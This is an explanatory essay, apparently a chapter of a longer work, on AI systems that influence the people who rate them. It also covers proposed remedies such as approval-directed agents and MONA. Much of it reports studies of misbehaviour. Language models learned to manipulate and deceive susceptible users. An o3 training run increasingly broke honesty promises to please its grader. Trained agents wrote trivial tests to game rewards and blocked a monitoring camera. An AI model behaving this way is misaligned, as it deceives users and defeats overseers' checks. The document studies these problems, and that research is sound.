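A forecast of public opinion can change public opinion. If a city announces that residents will probably rate a plan 70, some may take that as a sign that the plan is good. The plans themselves can change people more than the forecast does, as the reassuring reports did in the pipe example. The ratings a predictor has to match then depend partly on the system that uses the predictor.

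A system that influences the people whose ratings it predicts can score better without doing anything useful. It can make people easier to predict if it is scored on accuracy, or easier to please if it is scored on predicted approval.

### Becoming easier to predict

Statisticians call a prediction *performative* if it changes the outcome it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues set out the standard theory in 2020. Suppose the average rating of a plan turns out to be

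20 + 0.6 × published forecast.

If the city publishes a forecast of 30, residents rate the plan 38. The city retrains its predictor and publishes 38, and residents rate the plan 42.8. The next rating is 45.7, and the sequence approaches 50, where forecast and rating agree. Each round shrinks the remaining gap to 60 per cent of its previous size. If raising the forecast by one point raised the rating by more than one point, the gap would grow instead. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges if the loss is well-behaved and people respond weakly enough to the model.

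At 50 the predictor passes any test on new ratings, although residents might have rated the plan quite differently if the city had published nothing. This drift can occur without any incentive, because each retraining fits the predictor to the latest ratings.

Comparing forecasts by how accurate they turn out to be creates an incentive to influence people's ratings. For the three residents who rated a repair 40, 55 and 70, the best prediction was 55, with a loss of 150. Suppose that publishing a forecast of 55 doesn't change their opinions, but publishing 90 creates a bandwagon effect and they answer 88, 90 and 92. The loss falls to about 3, though the repair is the same. Both forecasts are *performatively stable*, meaning that each is the best fit to the ratings it produces. Only the forecast of 90 is *performatively optimal*, meaning that it has the lowest loss when its effect on people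 is taken into account.

### Becoming easier to please

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when an AI can change the people it serves. In the paper's model, a person's ratings depend on their cognitive state (their preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the AI's actions can alter.

Their main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories and would rate being shown them at −100. Seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would rate the same material at +100. If a system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him the material scores −100 at the first step and +100 at every later one. The total becomes positive at the third step and reaches 800 after ten.

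Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple settings where the person has two possible states and cannot return to the original one. If the best average rating is higher after the person changes than before, then over a long enough period every optimal policy changes the person. This is because the loss in ratings from making the change happens once, while the gain recurs at each step. Even if the change loses 100 points and gains only 0.1 per step, the total rating is higher after more than 1,000 steps.

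A system can also change people in a way they would oppose both before and after the change. In another of the paper's examples, a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, the person rates everything 20 points higher, so being left alone gets 25 and further influence gets 20. The person prefers to be left alone in both states. But over ten steps, leaving the person alone earns a total of 50, while influencing them nine times and stopping at the last step earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185.

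That calculation assumes that a 20 from one state means as much as a 20 from the other, and that adding up ratings over time makes sense. A city that sums yearly ratings makes the same assumptions without noticing. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers dispute both.

### When influence pays

For training to favour influencing people, the system's outputs have to affect them, the training process has to give credit for that effect, and their later ratings have to reach the training data or the score.

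| Arrangement | What the process favours |
|---|---|
| A predictor fits old ratings, and the raters never see its forecasts | Accuracy about existing opinions |
| A city publishes forecasts and refits the predictor to the ratings that follow | No particular influence, though forecasts and opinions can drift together |
| A company tries several predictors on the public and keeps the most accurate | Making people easier to predict |
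| A model learns from the same users' ratings over months | Making people easier to please |
| A model learns from a frozen predictor | Whatever the original raters would have rated highly |

The third arrangement is easy to overlook. Suppose a company gives each of ten towns its own predictor, trained only to fit past ratings, with no reference to its effect on residents. After a year, the company keeps the predictor with the lowest error and copies it to the other towns. If one predictor's forecasts happened to make residents think alike, their ratings would be easier to predict, and that predictor would have a good chance of being chosen.

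Krueger and colleagues described this problem in 2020. They called an algorithm's changes to the distribution of its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*, and they called the incentive to cause it hidden when ordinary training does not reward such changes. In their experiments, adding an outer loop that tuned learners according to their results could reveal the incentive, and learners then improved their scores by changing their inputs. As a remedy, they kept moving learners between groups of users, so that a learner rarely benefited from the changes it had caused.

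### Choosing greedily and retraining

Carroll and colleagues show that a system can shape its users even if it picks only one item at a time. They consider a recommender that predicts a long-term measure, such as how long a user will keep watching in the current session, and shows the item with the highest prediction. YouTube did something like this in 2016. The system doesn't plan the rest of the session, but its engineers regularly retrain the predictor on what users did.

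Let Q(s, a) be the expected total of the long-term measure if the system takes action a with a person in state s and then follows its current policy. Each round has two steps:

- Engineers refit the predictor to data from the policy in use, which gives an estimate of Q for that policy.
- The system adopts a new policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated Q in every state.

If the estimates are accurate, the new policy is at least as good as the old one. Taking the best first action and then following the old policy cannot lower the expected total. The same holds for the second action, the third, and so on, until the new policy has replaced the old one throughout. The process stops when no replacement raises any total. At that point, with V(s) as the expected total from state s,

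V(s) = the highest value, over all actions, of (reward now + expected V of the next state).

This is the standard condition for a policy that maximises the total over the whole period. Reinforcement learning researchers call the procedure policy iteration.

Suppose a company runs a system in hundreds of towns for three-year terms. Each year the system chooses between a plain report on the water pipes and a cheerful campaign, and predicts the sum of residents' ratings for the rest of the term. Residents rate a plain report 50 and their first campaign 30, because they dislike being sold to. The campaign makes them complacent, and from then on they rate plain reports 40 and campaigns 80. At first the towns publish plain reports, except for a few campaigns the company tries at random.

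| Predictor's data | Plain report in year one | Campaign in year one |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 50 + 50 + 50 = 150 | 30 + 40 + 40 = 110 |
| After retraining | 50 + 50 + 50 = 150 | 30 + 80 + 80 = 190 |

In the first round, plain reports follow almost every campaign, so the system predicts low ratings for starting with a campaign. It still learns that complacent residents prefer campaigns, and it starts using them wherever residents are already complacent. After retraining, its prediction for a first campaign includes the high ratings of the campaigns that now follow it. The system then starts a campaign in every new town, although it has only ever picked the option with the highest predicted rating.

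Carroll and colleagues conclude that such a recommender effectively plans as far ahead as the longest-term measure it predicts. They add that good estimates of Q are hard to get, that users also change for other reasons, and that real recommenders filter and reorder their suggestions. Nobody has measured how much these complications weaken the effect. In this example, predicting only the current year's rating would keep campaigns out of new towns, but it would encourage clickbait, which attracts attention but erodes trust over time.

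### Which of a person's preferences should count

It seems obvious that the system should not turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but his objecting now cannot be the reason, because people also object to changes they later have good reason to welcome. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired person to exercise. The person would rather be left alone when tired but would rather be nudged when energised. Many people would find this influence acceptable, or at least not obviously wrong, so the ratings alone cannot settle which state's preferences the system should follow.

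The paper calls a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy would get the person's highest rating in every state they could reach. It compares eight rules for such cases and finds a serious fault in each.

| Ratings that count | Main fault |
|---|---|
| Those the person gives at each moment | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist |
| Those the person gives at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation pays even over a single step |
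| Those the person gives at the start | The person may never be allowed to change their mind |
| Those the person would have given at each moment without the system | The system gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| Those given at each moment, if the system leaves the person's development unchanged | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Those for the present step alone | Influence that works immediately still pays |
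| Those of one state chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Those of every reachable state, each of which must do at least as well as without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Ordinary training on human comparisons comes closest to the second rule, because raters judge a reply after reading it. A reply can therefore get a higher rating by persuading the rater through flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward facts.

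A system that relies on the person's original ratings may still change how that person rates things. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that uses his original ratings would urge him to become one, and would keep encouraging him after he became a poet and hated it.

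The last rule in the table is the paper's own proposal. It permits no influence in Bob's case, but it does allow some useful influence in others. For example, Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

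The pipe example is easier than these in one respect, because the reassured residents hold a false belief about their pipes. That gives a council a reason to discount their ratings without choosing between two sets of values. Derek and the tired person are not misinformed, and no extra fact about their lives would settle whose ratings should count. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do so.

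### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

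Training can favour manipulating only the users who are susceptible to it. Suppose 2 per cent of users are susceptible, and manipulation raises their ratings by 50 points and lowers everyone else's by 10. Manipulating everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 × 50 − 0.98 × 10 = −8.8 points, so training discourages it. Manipulating only the susceptible users raises the average by 1 point, so training favours it if the model can tell users apart. A tester who reads 30 randomly chosen conversations has a 55 per cent chance of seeing no susceptible users.

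The researchers also tried further safety training and AI judges that filtered out bad replies. These helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to exploit this incentive, but because language models played the users, it doesn't show how many real people would be susceptible.

### Models that follow the grader

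A model can get high ratings without representing the rating process, just as a polite person may never think about being liked. A model that represents the process and acts on what it expects the grader to reward is more worrying. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this behaviour *reward-seeking* and tests for it. If the grader is a person, such a model may change that person's opinion whenever this is the easiest way to get a high rating.

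A model that follows its developers' wishes and a model that follows its grader behave identically as long as the developers and the grader agree. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents in which the two disagree. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. If the copies then behave differently in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

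Stating the preferences in a prompt works less well, because models often recognise the contrast as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The team applied the method to several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had explicitly promised to be honest but could finish only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did.

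| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's behaviour came to depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The pattern was similar for trivial coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model on average sided increasingly with the grader over users or developers as training went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after other people trained it to cheat on tests.

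These experiments are good evidence that training can make a model more sensitive to its grader. But the graders were automatic, and no model changed anybody's opinion. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model would have. The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect.

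Varied training may encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If training consists of 10,000 episodes in a single environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward in all of them. If the episodes are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each such trick can earn reward in only 10, while working out what the grader rewards can still succeed in every episode.

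*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. The toy model cannot show how often this happens in large language models, but the prediction matters because more varied training is the usual way to correct a model that has learned the wrong goal. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work for reward-seeking, since a competent reward-seeker also earns high reward in the new environments.

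### Judging a plan by the rater of today

One proposed solution is for the system to judge each plan by what the rater thinks of it now, including its effects on the rater, and to ignore the rating the rater will give afterwards.

The idea extends an older solution to a simpler problem. An agent that tries to maximise the output of its goal function can do so by rewriting the function to output a huge number. To prevent this, designers can have the agent evaluate plans with its current function. If that function counts paintings, a plan to rewrite it gets a low score because it produces no paintings. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of AI agents, called the original failure the "easy problem of wireheading" in 2018.

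In Demski's "hard problem", the agent maximises a person's evaluation, so it gains by deceiving or manipulating that person. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) reports Demski's suggestion that Christiano's approval-directed agents solve this in a parallel way. The person evaluates the plan before it is carried out, so a plan to brainwash them normally gets a low score.

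In the pipe example, the two kinds of rating might look like this:

| Policy | Rating after the plan has affected residents | Rating today, with its effects on residents explained | Value over twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair now | 55 | 55 | 80 |
| Postpone | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| Postpone and publish reassuring reports | 80 | 15 | 20 |

A system that uses the later ratings still chooses the reports, while one that uses today's ratings chooses plain postponement, which lowers the regret from 60 to 40. Using today's ratings removes the reward for misleading residents, but it doesn't correct the mistake they already make about repairs.

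Asking residents to rate a plan in advance works only if they understand what it will do to them. A plan they would rate 15 if they understood it might get 75 if its description mentions "a public information programme". The description can also persuade residents, since they have to read or hear it before they can rate the plan.

Over a longer period, the system has to keep collecting ratings, and the rater changes. Carroll and colleagues analyse a system that always plans by the person's current ratings. This helps Derek, because the assistant stops encouraging him once he dislikes being a poet, but it doesn't help Bob if he becomes a conspiracy theorist by accident, because the system then keeps showing him the conspiracy theories he now wants. Planning by current ratings removes the reward for planning to change people, but it doesn't protect them from unplanned changes.

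### Pride as a working example

Byrnes doubts that Christiano's methods for building such an agent would work, but thinks human psychology shows that the basic idea can. Suppose Alex is proud of being honest and greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval, and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. But when Alex imagines Hugh learning of the plan, he imagines him being appalled. The plan feels bad to Alex while he is still considering it, so he is unlikely to carry it out.

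The imagined Hugh has the same role as the current rater in Demski's scheme. Byrnes attributes the feeling to an innate drive he calls "Approval Reward", which gives people a small burst of pleasure when they think of themselves as someone their idols would admire. The drive is a hypothesis about the brain, but the everyday observation doesn't depend on it. Byrnes accepts that other motives can outweigh pride, so Alex might still deceive Hugh.

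The example shows that an intelligent agent can want someone's approval and still dislike the idea of winning it dishonestly. It is weaker evidence that engineers can reproduce this in a machine, or that it would persist in an agent far more capable than Hugh. Byrnes names two problems, both from Demski, and says he doesn't know how to solve them.

One problem is that no human can inspect the plans. An AI doing useful work might consider billions or trillions of them, in terms that people cannot read. It would need a learned model of the supervisor to rate them, and the model's ratings will sometimes differ from the real supervisor's. A search through a trillion plans is then likely to find ones that the model overrates, as in the earlier examples of optimisation against an imperfect predictor.

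The other problem is the supervisor's competence. Suppose an AI working on nanotechnology considers a physical effect that its supervisor has never heard of. An accurate imitation of the supervisor cannot evaluate the idea, because the supervisor couldn't either. One commenter suggests rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated supervisor understands well enough to repeat the experiments. That might help with physics, where a failed experiment can expose a bad explanation, but not with forecasts that span decades.

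### Imagined approval and real feedback

Another commenter on Byrnes's post objects that nothing corrects imagined approval. If the imagined Hugh comes to approve of things that are not good, Alex gets no signal that anything has gone wrong. The commenter also can't think of anyone working on philosophy or long-term strategy whose main motive is the imagined approval of historical or fictional figures. Those who do this work seem to want approval from living people.

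Byrnes answers that it doesn't matter what people mainly do, because some people sometimes act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that those they love most will despise them for it. A brain can therefore work this way, and studying how may be useful. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't answer the objection for anyone who wants to use the design.

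For a rating predictor, the objection is that the city faces a problem whether or not it updates its model of today's residents. Without updates, the model keeps its errors and misses every legitimate change of mind. But if the city adds new ratings, the system can influence them, and the incentive to make people easier to please may return.

A partial solution is to update the system only with ratings from people it has not influenced. The company in the earlier example could leave 50 randomly chosen towns out of its programme. If residents there rate postponement 70 and residents elsewhere rate it 80, the programme has probably raised the rating by about 10 points, and the company could train on the ratings from the 50 towns. This resembles the rule in Carroll and colleagues' table that uses the ratings people would have given without the system. It has the same drawback, because the company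 would also discard whatever residents had rightly learned from the programme. It also stops working when news from the other towns reaches the 50, or when the system has spread to every town.

### Predictors without aims

A different proposal would build the whole system around a predictor with no aims about the world. It would output the most probable answer and never choose an answer for its effects. People would ask it which action they will consider best in hindsight, and an agent would carry out that action.

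There is some reason to expect ordinary training to produce predictors of this kind. When a model learns from a fixed set of questions and answers, it can lower its loss only by matching those answers better. It cannot change the answers, so training gives it no practice in making its predictions come true.

Developers could test a training method with questions whose correct answers depend on the model's reply. Suppose a model must predict whether Thursday's council meeting will be full. If it replies "yes", the council will run free buses and the hall is certain to fill. If it replies "no", there will be no buses and a 75 per cent chance that seats will stay empty. A model that picks its reply to be right will reply "yes", but according to the proposal, a model without aims should reply "no" because council meetings are rarely full.

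The test does not decisively show whether a model has aims. A model that predicts it will reply "no" should also predict empty seats, and one that predicts it will reply "yes" should predict a full hall. Each forecast is reasonable given that the model makes it, so a model without aims could give either. A capable model might also recognise the test, as some models did in Højmark and colleagues' work.

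The question about the best action is ambiguous in the same way. If the predictor recommends repairing the pipes, residents may call that the best choice in twenty years. If it recommends postponing repairs and issuing reassuring reports, the reports may mislead residents into being just as content. Either answer would come true if followed, so a predictor could give the harmful one without intending to mislead. Developers might add training examples in which cheating was possible and the honest action counted as correct, but whether a model would apply the lesson to public policy is unknown.

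A system can also behave as if it had aims even when its predictor has none. In the three-year example, the predictor only estimated sums of ratings, and a simple rule picked the highest estimate. After one round of retraining, the system ran campaigns in every new town.

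## Approving actions one step at a time, without waiting for results

The system in the three-year example learned to start campaigns because engineers kept refitting its predictor to residents' later ratings. One proposed fix is to have an overseer judge each action when the system proposes it, and to give the system no credit for ratings that come afterwards. The overseer can think about the distant future for as long as they like, but must judge the action before seeing its results.

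### Doing what the overseer would approve of

The idea goes back to 2014, when Christiano proposed an approval-directed agent, which takes the action it predicts its overseer would rate highest after long thought. The description on Arbital calls the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh. Hugh rarely has to rate anything himself, so he could spend the day at the beach while many agents like Arthur act on predictions of his ratings.

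Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so whoever is weaker limits how good the decisions are. If Arthur is a superb chess player and Hugh is a beginner, Arthur plays the moves Hugh would think are good and loses games he could have won.

Christiano suggests several ways to raise this limit. The imagined Hugh can spend hours on a decision that Arthur must make in a second, with help from computers and assistants. He can also rate much smaller decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next. A program that makes billions of well-judged small choices could play far better than its overseer. Arthur could also advise Hugh, or oversee a more powerful successor. But these methods make the predictions harder to check, since nobody can observe what Hugh would say after hours of thought about each of a billion choices.

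### Careless ratings and a doubtful bridge

Christiano argues that this design fails gracefully. An agent with a flawed goal might hide the flaw to keep people from interfering. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, however, Arthur would only do sloppy work, and Hugh would soon notice unless he had approved of actions that concealed the mistake. That exception applies to the pipe example, where residents like the reassuring reports that hide the state of the pipes, so the argument is weaker for overseers who enjoy good news than for careless ones.

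Ratings also have to reflect risk. Suppose Arthur reaches a bridge that he thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives, although a sensible person would stop.

Christiano proposes two changes and thinks Hugh should probably make both. Hugh can judge actions by what Arthur knew at the time, so that driving across gets a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. He can also make the ratings reflect how good or bad each result would be. If crossing a sound bridge gets 1, stopping gets 0.9 and driving onto a collapsing bridge gets −100, the expected rating for driving is

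0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

so Arthur stops.

Comparisons can hide risk in the same way. If raters know whether the bridge held and prefer driving in 99 cases out of 100, the standard formula scores driving ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 units above stopping, no matter how bad the outcome was in the hundredth case. A city that learned from such comparisons could adopt a plan with a 1 per cent chance of poisoning its water.

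### Goals inside the predictor

Arthur may need to plan in order to predict Hugh well. For example, he might run a calculation or look something up because he expects it to improve his prediction. The predictor would then have a goal of its own, even though the agent as a whole was supposed to have none.

Christiano responds by applying the same procedure inside the predictor, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. Arthur would then not search for actions that Hugh overrates, since Hugh would not approve of that search. But predicting Hugh's approval also takes calculation, and Arthur cannot seek approval for every step of it, so at the lowest level Arthur has to follow fixed instructions and rules of thumb.

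Christiano called this probably the most important question for further research, and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. He was more worried about methods that search through many possible agents and keep those that behave well, because designers have little control over how those agents work internally. An agent that maximises reported approval in every test might not do so in other situations.

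### Rewarding only the current step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned approval direction into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*). Training optimizes only the current step, but the overseer considers longer-term effects when approving it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action that maximises

reward now + γ × (next reward) + γ² × (the reward after that) + …

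where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects:

reward now + approval now.

The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which several steps together earn a high score that the designers would not want to give. Suppose a maintenance system first decides where to put leak sensors and later earns a reward for how few leaks the sensors detect. Under this method, a water engineer approves or disapproves of the sensor plan before anyone installs it.

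| Sensor plan | Engineer's approval | Later reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the whole network | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Only on new pipes | 6 | 10 | 16 |

Ordinary training (with γ = 1) favours the plan that monitors only new pipes, because its total is higher. MONA favours monitoring the whole network, which scores 8 against the other plan's 6. The engineer only has to find the new-pipes plan slightly less useful, and doesn't have to work out how it would inflate the later reward. If the engineer rated both plans 7, MONA would favour neither.

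This also keeps the agent from staying at the stepping stone, where it could collect credit for future progress every turn without moving on. An agent trained with MONA doesn't add up credit over time. At each step it compares staying with moving on, and it moves on if the overseer correctly gives the goal a higher value.

### Which incentives remain

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what an agent has an incentive to control, meaning anything that its action affects and that in turn affects a score in its objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on up to the final reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of these. With MONA, the objective for the current action contains no later rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control only the action's immediate result, its immediate reward and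 the approval.

The system can still gain by making the overseer think a bad action is good. The theorem is also about the training objective, and a trained model may behave differently. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah warn that a model might develop its own goals and use a single step to commit its future selves to them. Each step of a long exploit might also happen to look like the best choice to the overseer.

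MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the total reward that the best possible policy would earn from the next state onwards. If the approval instead equals the total that a human expert would earn from there, MONA does at least as well as the expert, as measured by the reward. In the second case, the system picks the best next action assuming the expert takes over afterwards, so its choice is at least as good as the expert's own.

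This is one round of the policy iteration described in the previous section. If engineers kept recalculating the approval from each new policy's results, further rounds would bring back full long-term planning. MONA's protection therefore depends on keeping the approval tied to the overseer's own judgement.

### A program that writes its own tests

In the team's first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to turn a description of a programming problem into ten tests and then write a program that passed them. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but it was not instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also let the program's reward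 reinforce the tests written before it.

The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds. Ordinary training earned more of the measured reward, but its programs did worse on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept out of training. After about 500 steps, the model trained the ordinary way was writing trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function.

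The comparison is fair in that both methods received the same feedback, but the set-up is artificial. Gemini was already so good at these problems that the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, a 2025 podcast interview with one of the researchers, Filan asked why MONA did not also lead to trivial tests, since a trivial test can be perfectly correct. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the scoring model also gave slightly higher scores to thorough tests. The team had not tried a scorer that judged only correctness. With such a scorer, he said, training would not have favoured trivial tests, but only the trained model's existing tendencies would have discouraged them. He considered the imperfect scorer realistic, because a human would also find ten identical tests odd.

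MONA therefore still requires an overseer who rates the first step of an exploit slightly lower than honest work, though this is much easier than recognising the exploit.

### Blocking the camera

The Camera Dropbox experiment uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. Each box pushed into the hole earns 1 point, and each move subtracts 0.01. The agent can earn a second point by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other into the hole, and then pushing in the first. A game lasts at most 50 moves, so the extra moves can never subtract more than half a point.

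In the main version, an algorithm calculated the best behaviour exactly for different planning horizons. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent did not block the camera, but it was more likely to do so with longer horizons. Adding random errors to the approval made agents with short horizons worse at the task, but even with large errors, the agent performed well at some horizon without blocking the camera. Without any approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

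The team also trained neural networks with a standard learning algorithm, averaging the results of ten trials for each method. Agents given ordinary training learned to block the camera, while those trained with MONA pushed in a single box. MONA also removed the habit from a network that always blocked the camera at the start of training. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

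The approval in these experiments came from a policy that already played the game as intended, so the approval accurately reflected how promising each position was. The results are good evidence that short-sighted training removes the exploit when the approval is accurate, but they don't show that people could provide such approval for a harder task.

### Who is allowed to look ahead

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

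| Source of the approval | How an exploit could still earn approval |
|---|---|
| The overseer judges whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | The overseer misjudges the action |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the AI carries on | The overseer misjudges where it leads |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or research team, does this for the overseer | The predictor foresees a high reward and doesn't report that it comes from an exploit |
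| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | The AI's first step nudges the overseer into completing the exploit |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | Any exploit that works in the simulator |
| The AI finishes the task in reality | Any exploit that works, as in ordinary training |

In the team's experiments, exploitation returned when they computed approval from outcomes.

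The paper allows approval to come from prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. However, it warns that traders might notice an exploit and bet on its success without telling the overseer. The blog post also lists prediction markets as acceptable. About three months later, the researchers set a stricter rule that the overseer must not use a highly accurate simulation of the future, such as a prediction market, and then rate the outcome it shows, because this would bring back the incentive for multi-step exploits.

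Better prediction can lead to worse choices in any design that relies on it. Suppose the city uses a market to forecast how residents will rate each pipe plan after living with it. An accurate market would forecast 80 for postponement with reassuring reports and 70 for postponement without them, and a system that used these forecasts as approval would choose the reports. A less accurate market that did not account for the reports' effect would forecast 70 for both, so the system would have no reason to add them. The accurate market leads to the worse choice because its forecast covers only the rating, not how the plan obtains it.

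In the interview, Filan said the danger arises when the overseer knows enough to foresee the high reward but not the bad way of getting it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve the step that leads to it, and one who sees how the exploit works will reject it. For example, an AI might propose setting up a company, and the overseer might correctly expect it to be profitable but not realise that the profits will come from fraud. Lindner agreed that this could happen with prediction markets, but thought it unlikely when a person simply thinks the plan through.

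A rating predictor can still provide the approval, as long as it predicts how the overseer would rate a proposed action now, not how people will rate it afterwards.

### When a model learns to approve

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal approval with a learned predictor. Two simple classifiers learned from examples of play. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to an exploit. Approval was the first probability minus the second.

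| Training | Exploited the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use data the original team released, so they are not an independent replication. In the third row, the agent failed at the task about 88 per cent of the time. Heath acknowledges that an agent which can hardly push a box into a hole has little opportunity to exploit the camera.

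The best run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. With more training, the agent might have learned the task, or it might have learned to block the camera. The test shows that the software works and that no exploit appeared early in training, but not whether the learned approval was safe or just too weak to teach the agent anything.

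The classifiers also needed examples labelled as exploits, so someone had to recognise the exploit beforehand, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can. A more informative test would train the approval predictor only on an overseer's opinions of single moves and run for the full million steps with many seeds.

### Good plans that nobody would approve

The overseer's limits also rule out some excellent strategies. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a brilliant move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think this move, known as Move 37, would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

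Filan, who follows computer Go, questioned the example because Lee Sedol took the move seriously when he saw it, and commentators soon seemed to understand it. Filan thought some openings AI has discovered were better examples, because people see their merits only after looking about ten moves ahead. He suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea and was optimistic, because he finds it much easier to judge a good research proposal than to think of one.

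The loss is therefore smaller where people can recognise a good idea once they see it. A water engineer might never think of a new way to reline old pipes but could approve it after reading an explanation. Letting the system explain its proposals allows the overseer to approve more of them, but it also gives the system more opportunity to mislead. If the engineer still can't make sense of a plan, it may have a high predicted score because it is brilliant or because it exploits the scoring. The most is lost by giving up such plans where the score is reliable, as it is in Go.

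The team proposed MONA for systems much more capable than those of early 2025, and for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They did not recommend using it at the time, because exploits were still fairly easy to detect and fix.

### Flattery within a single step

MONA does nothing to prevent exploits that need only one step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that just listed the right answer for each test. The penalty for length discouraged this.

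Short-sighted training can also teach a chatbot to flatter its users, because flattery takes only one reply. Lindner told Filan that RLHF as developers usually practise it is already a kind of MONA, because it optimises one response at a time.

The researchers argue that people can detect single-step exploits more easily, because one step gives a system fewer ways to mislead them and less time to reach unfamiliar situations. Lindner recommended using the longest step in which the system could not cause a catastrophe or start something irreversible. Whether a step is safe depends on what the system does as well as how long it takes. A year of routine pipe maintenance might be safe as a single step, but an afternoon spent signing a forty-year contract might not be.

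Even with well-chosen steps, the system serves long-term interests only as far as the overseer can foresee them. It still postpones the repair if the city's residents are the overseers, even when they understand what each plan will do to them, but it repairs the pipes if the overseer is a water engineer who foresees the burst mains. MONA doesn't determine who the overseer should be, and the engineer may still misjudge how much disruption residents would accept to prevent leaks.

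### Foresight against hindsight

Liang and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They trained shopping assistants on ratings given after simulated purchases, because an assistant can raise ratings given before the results are known by making customers too optimistic. Training with hindsight also helped outside shopping. On a set of tests for invented facts, a model's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training with hindsight, but fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

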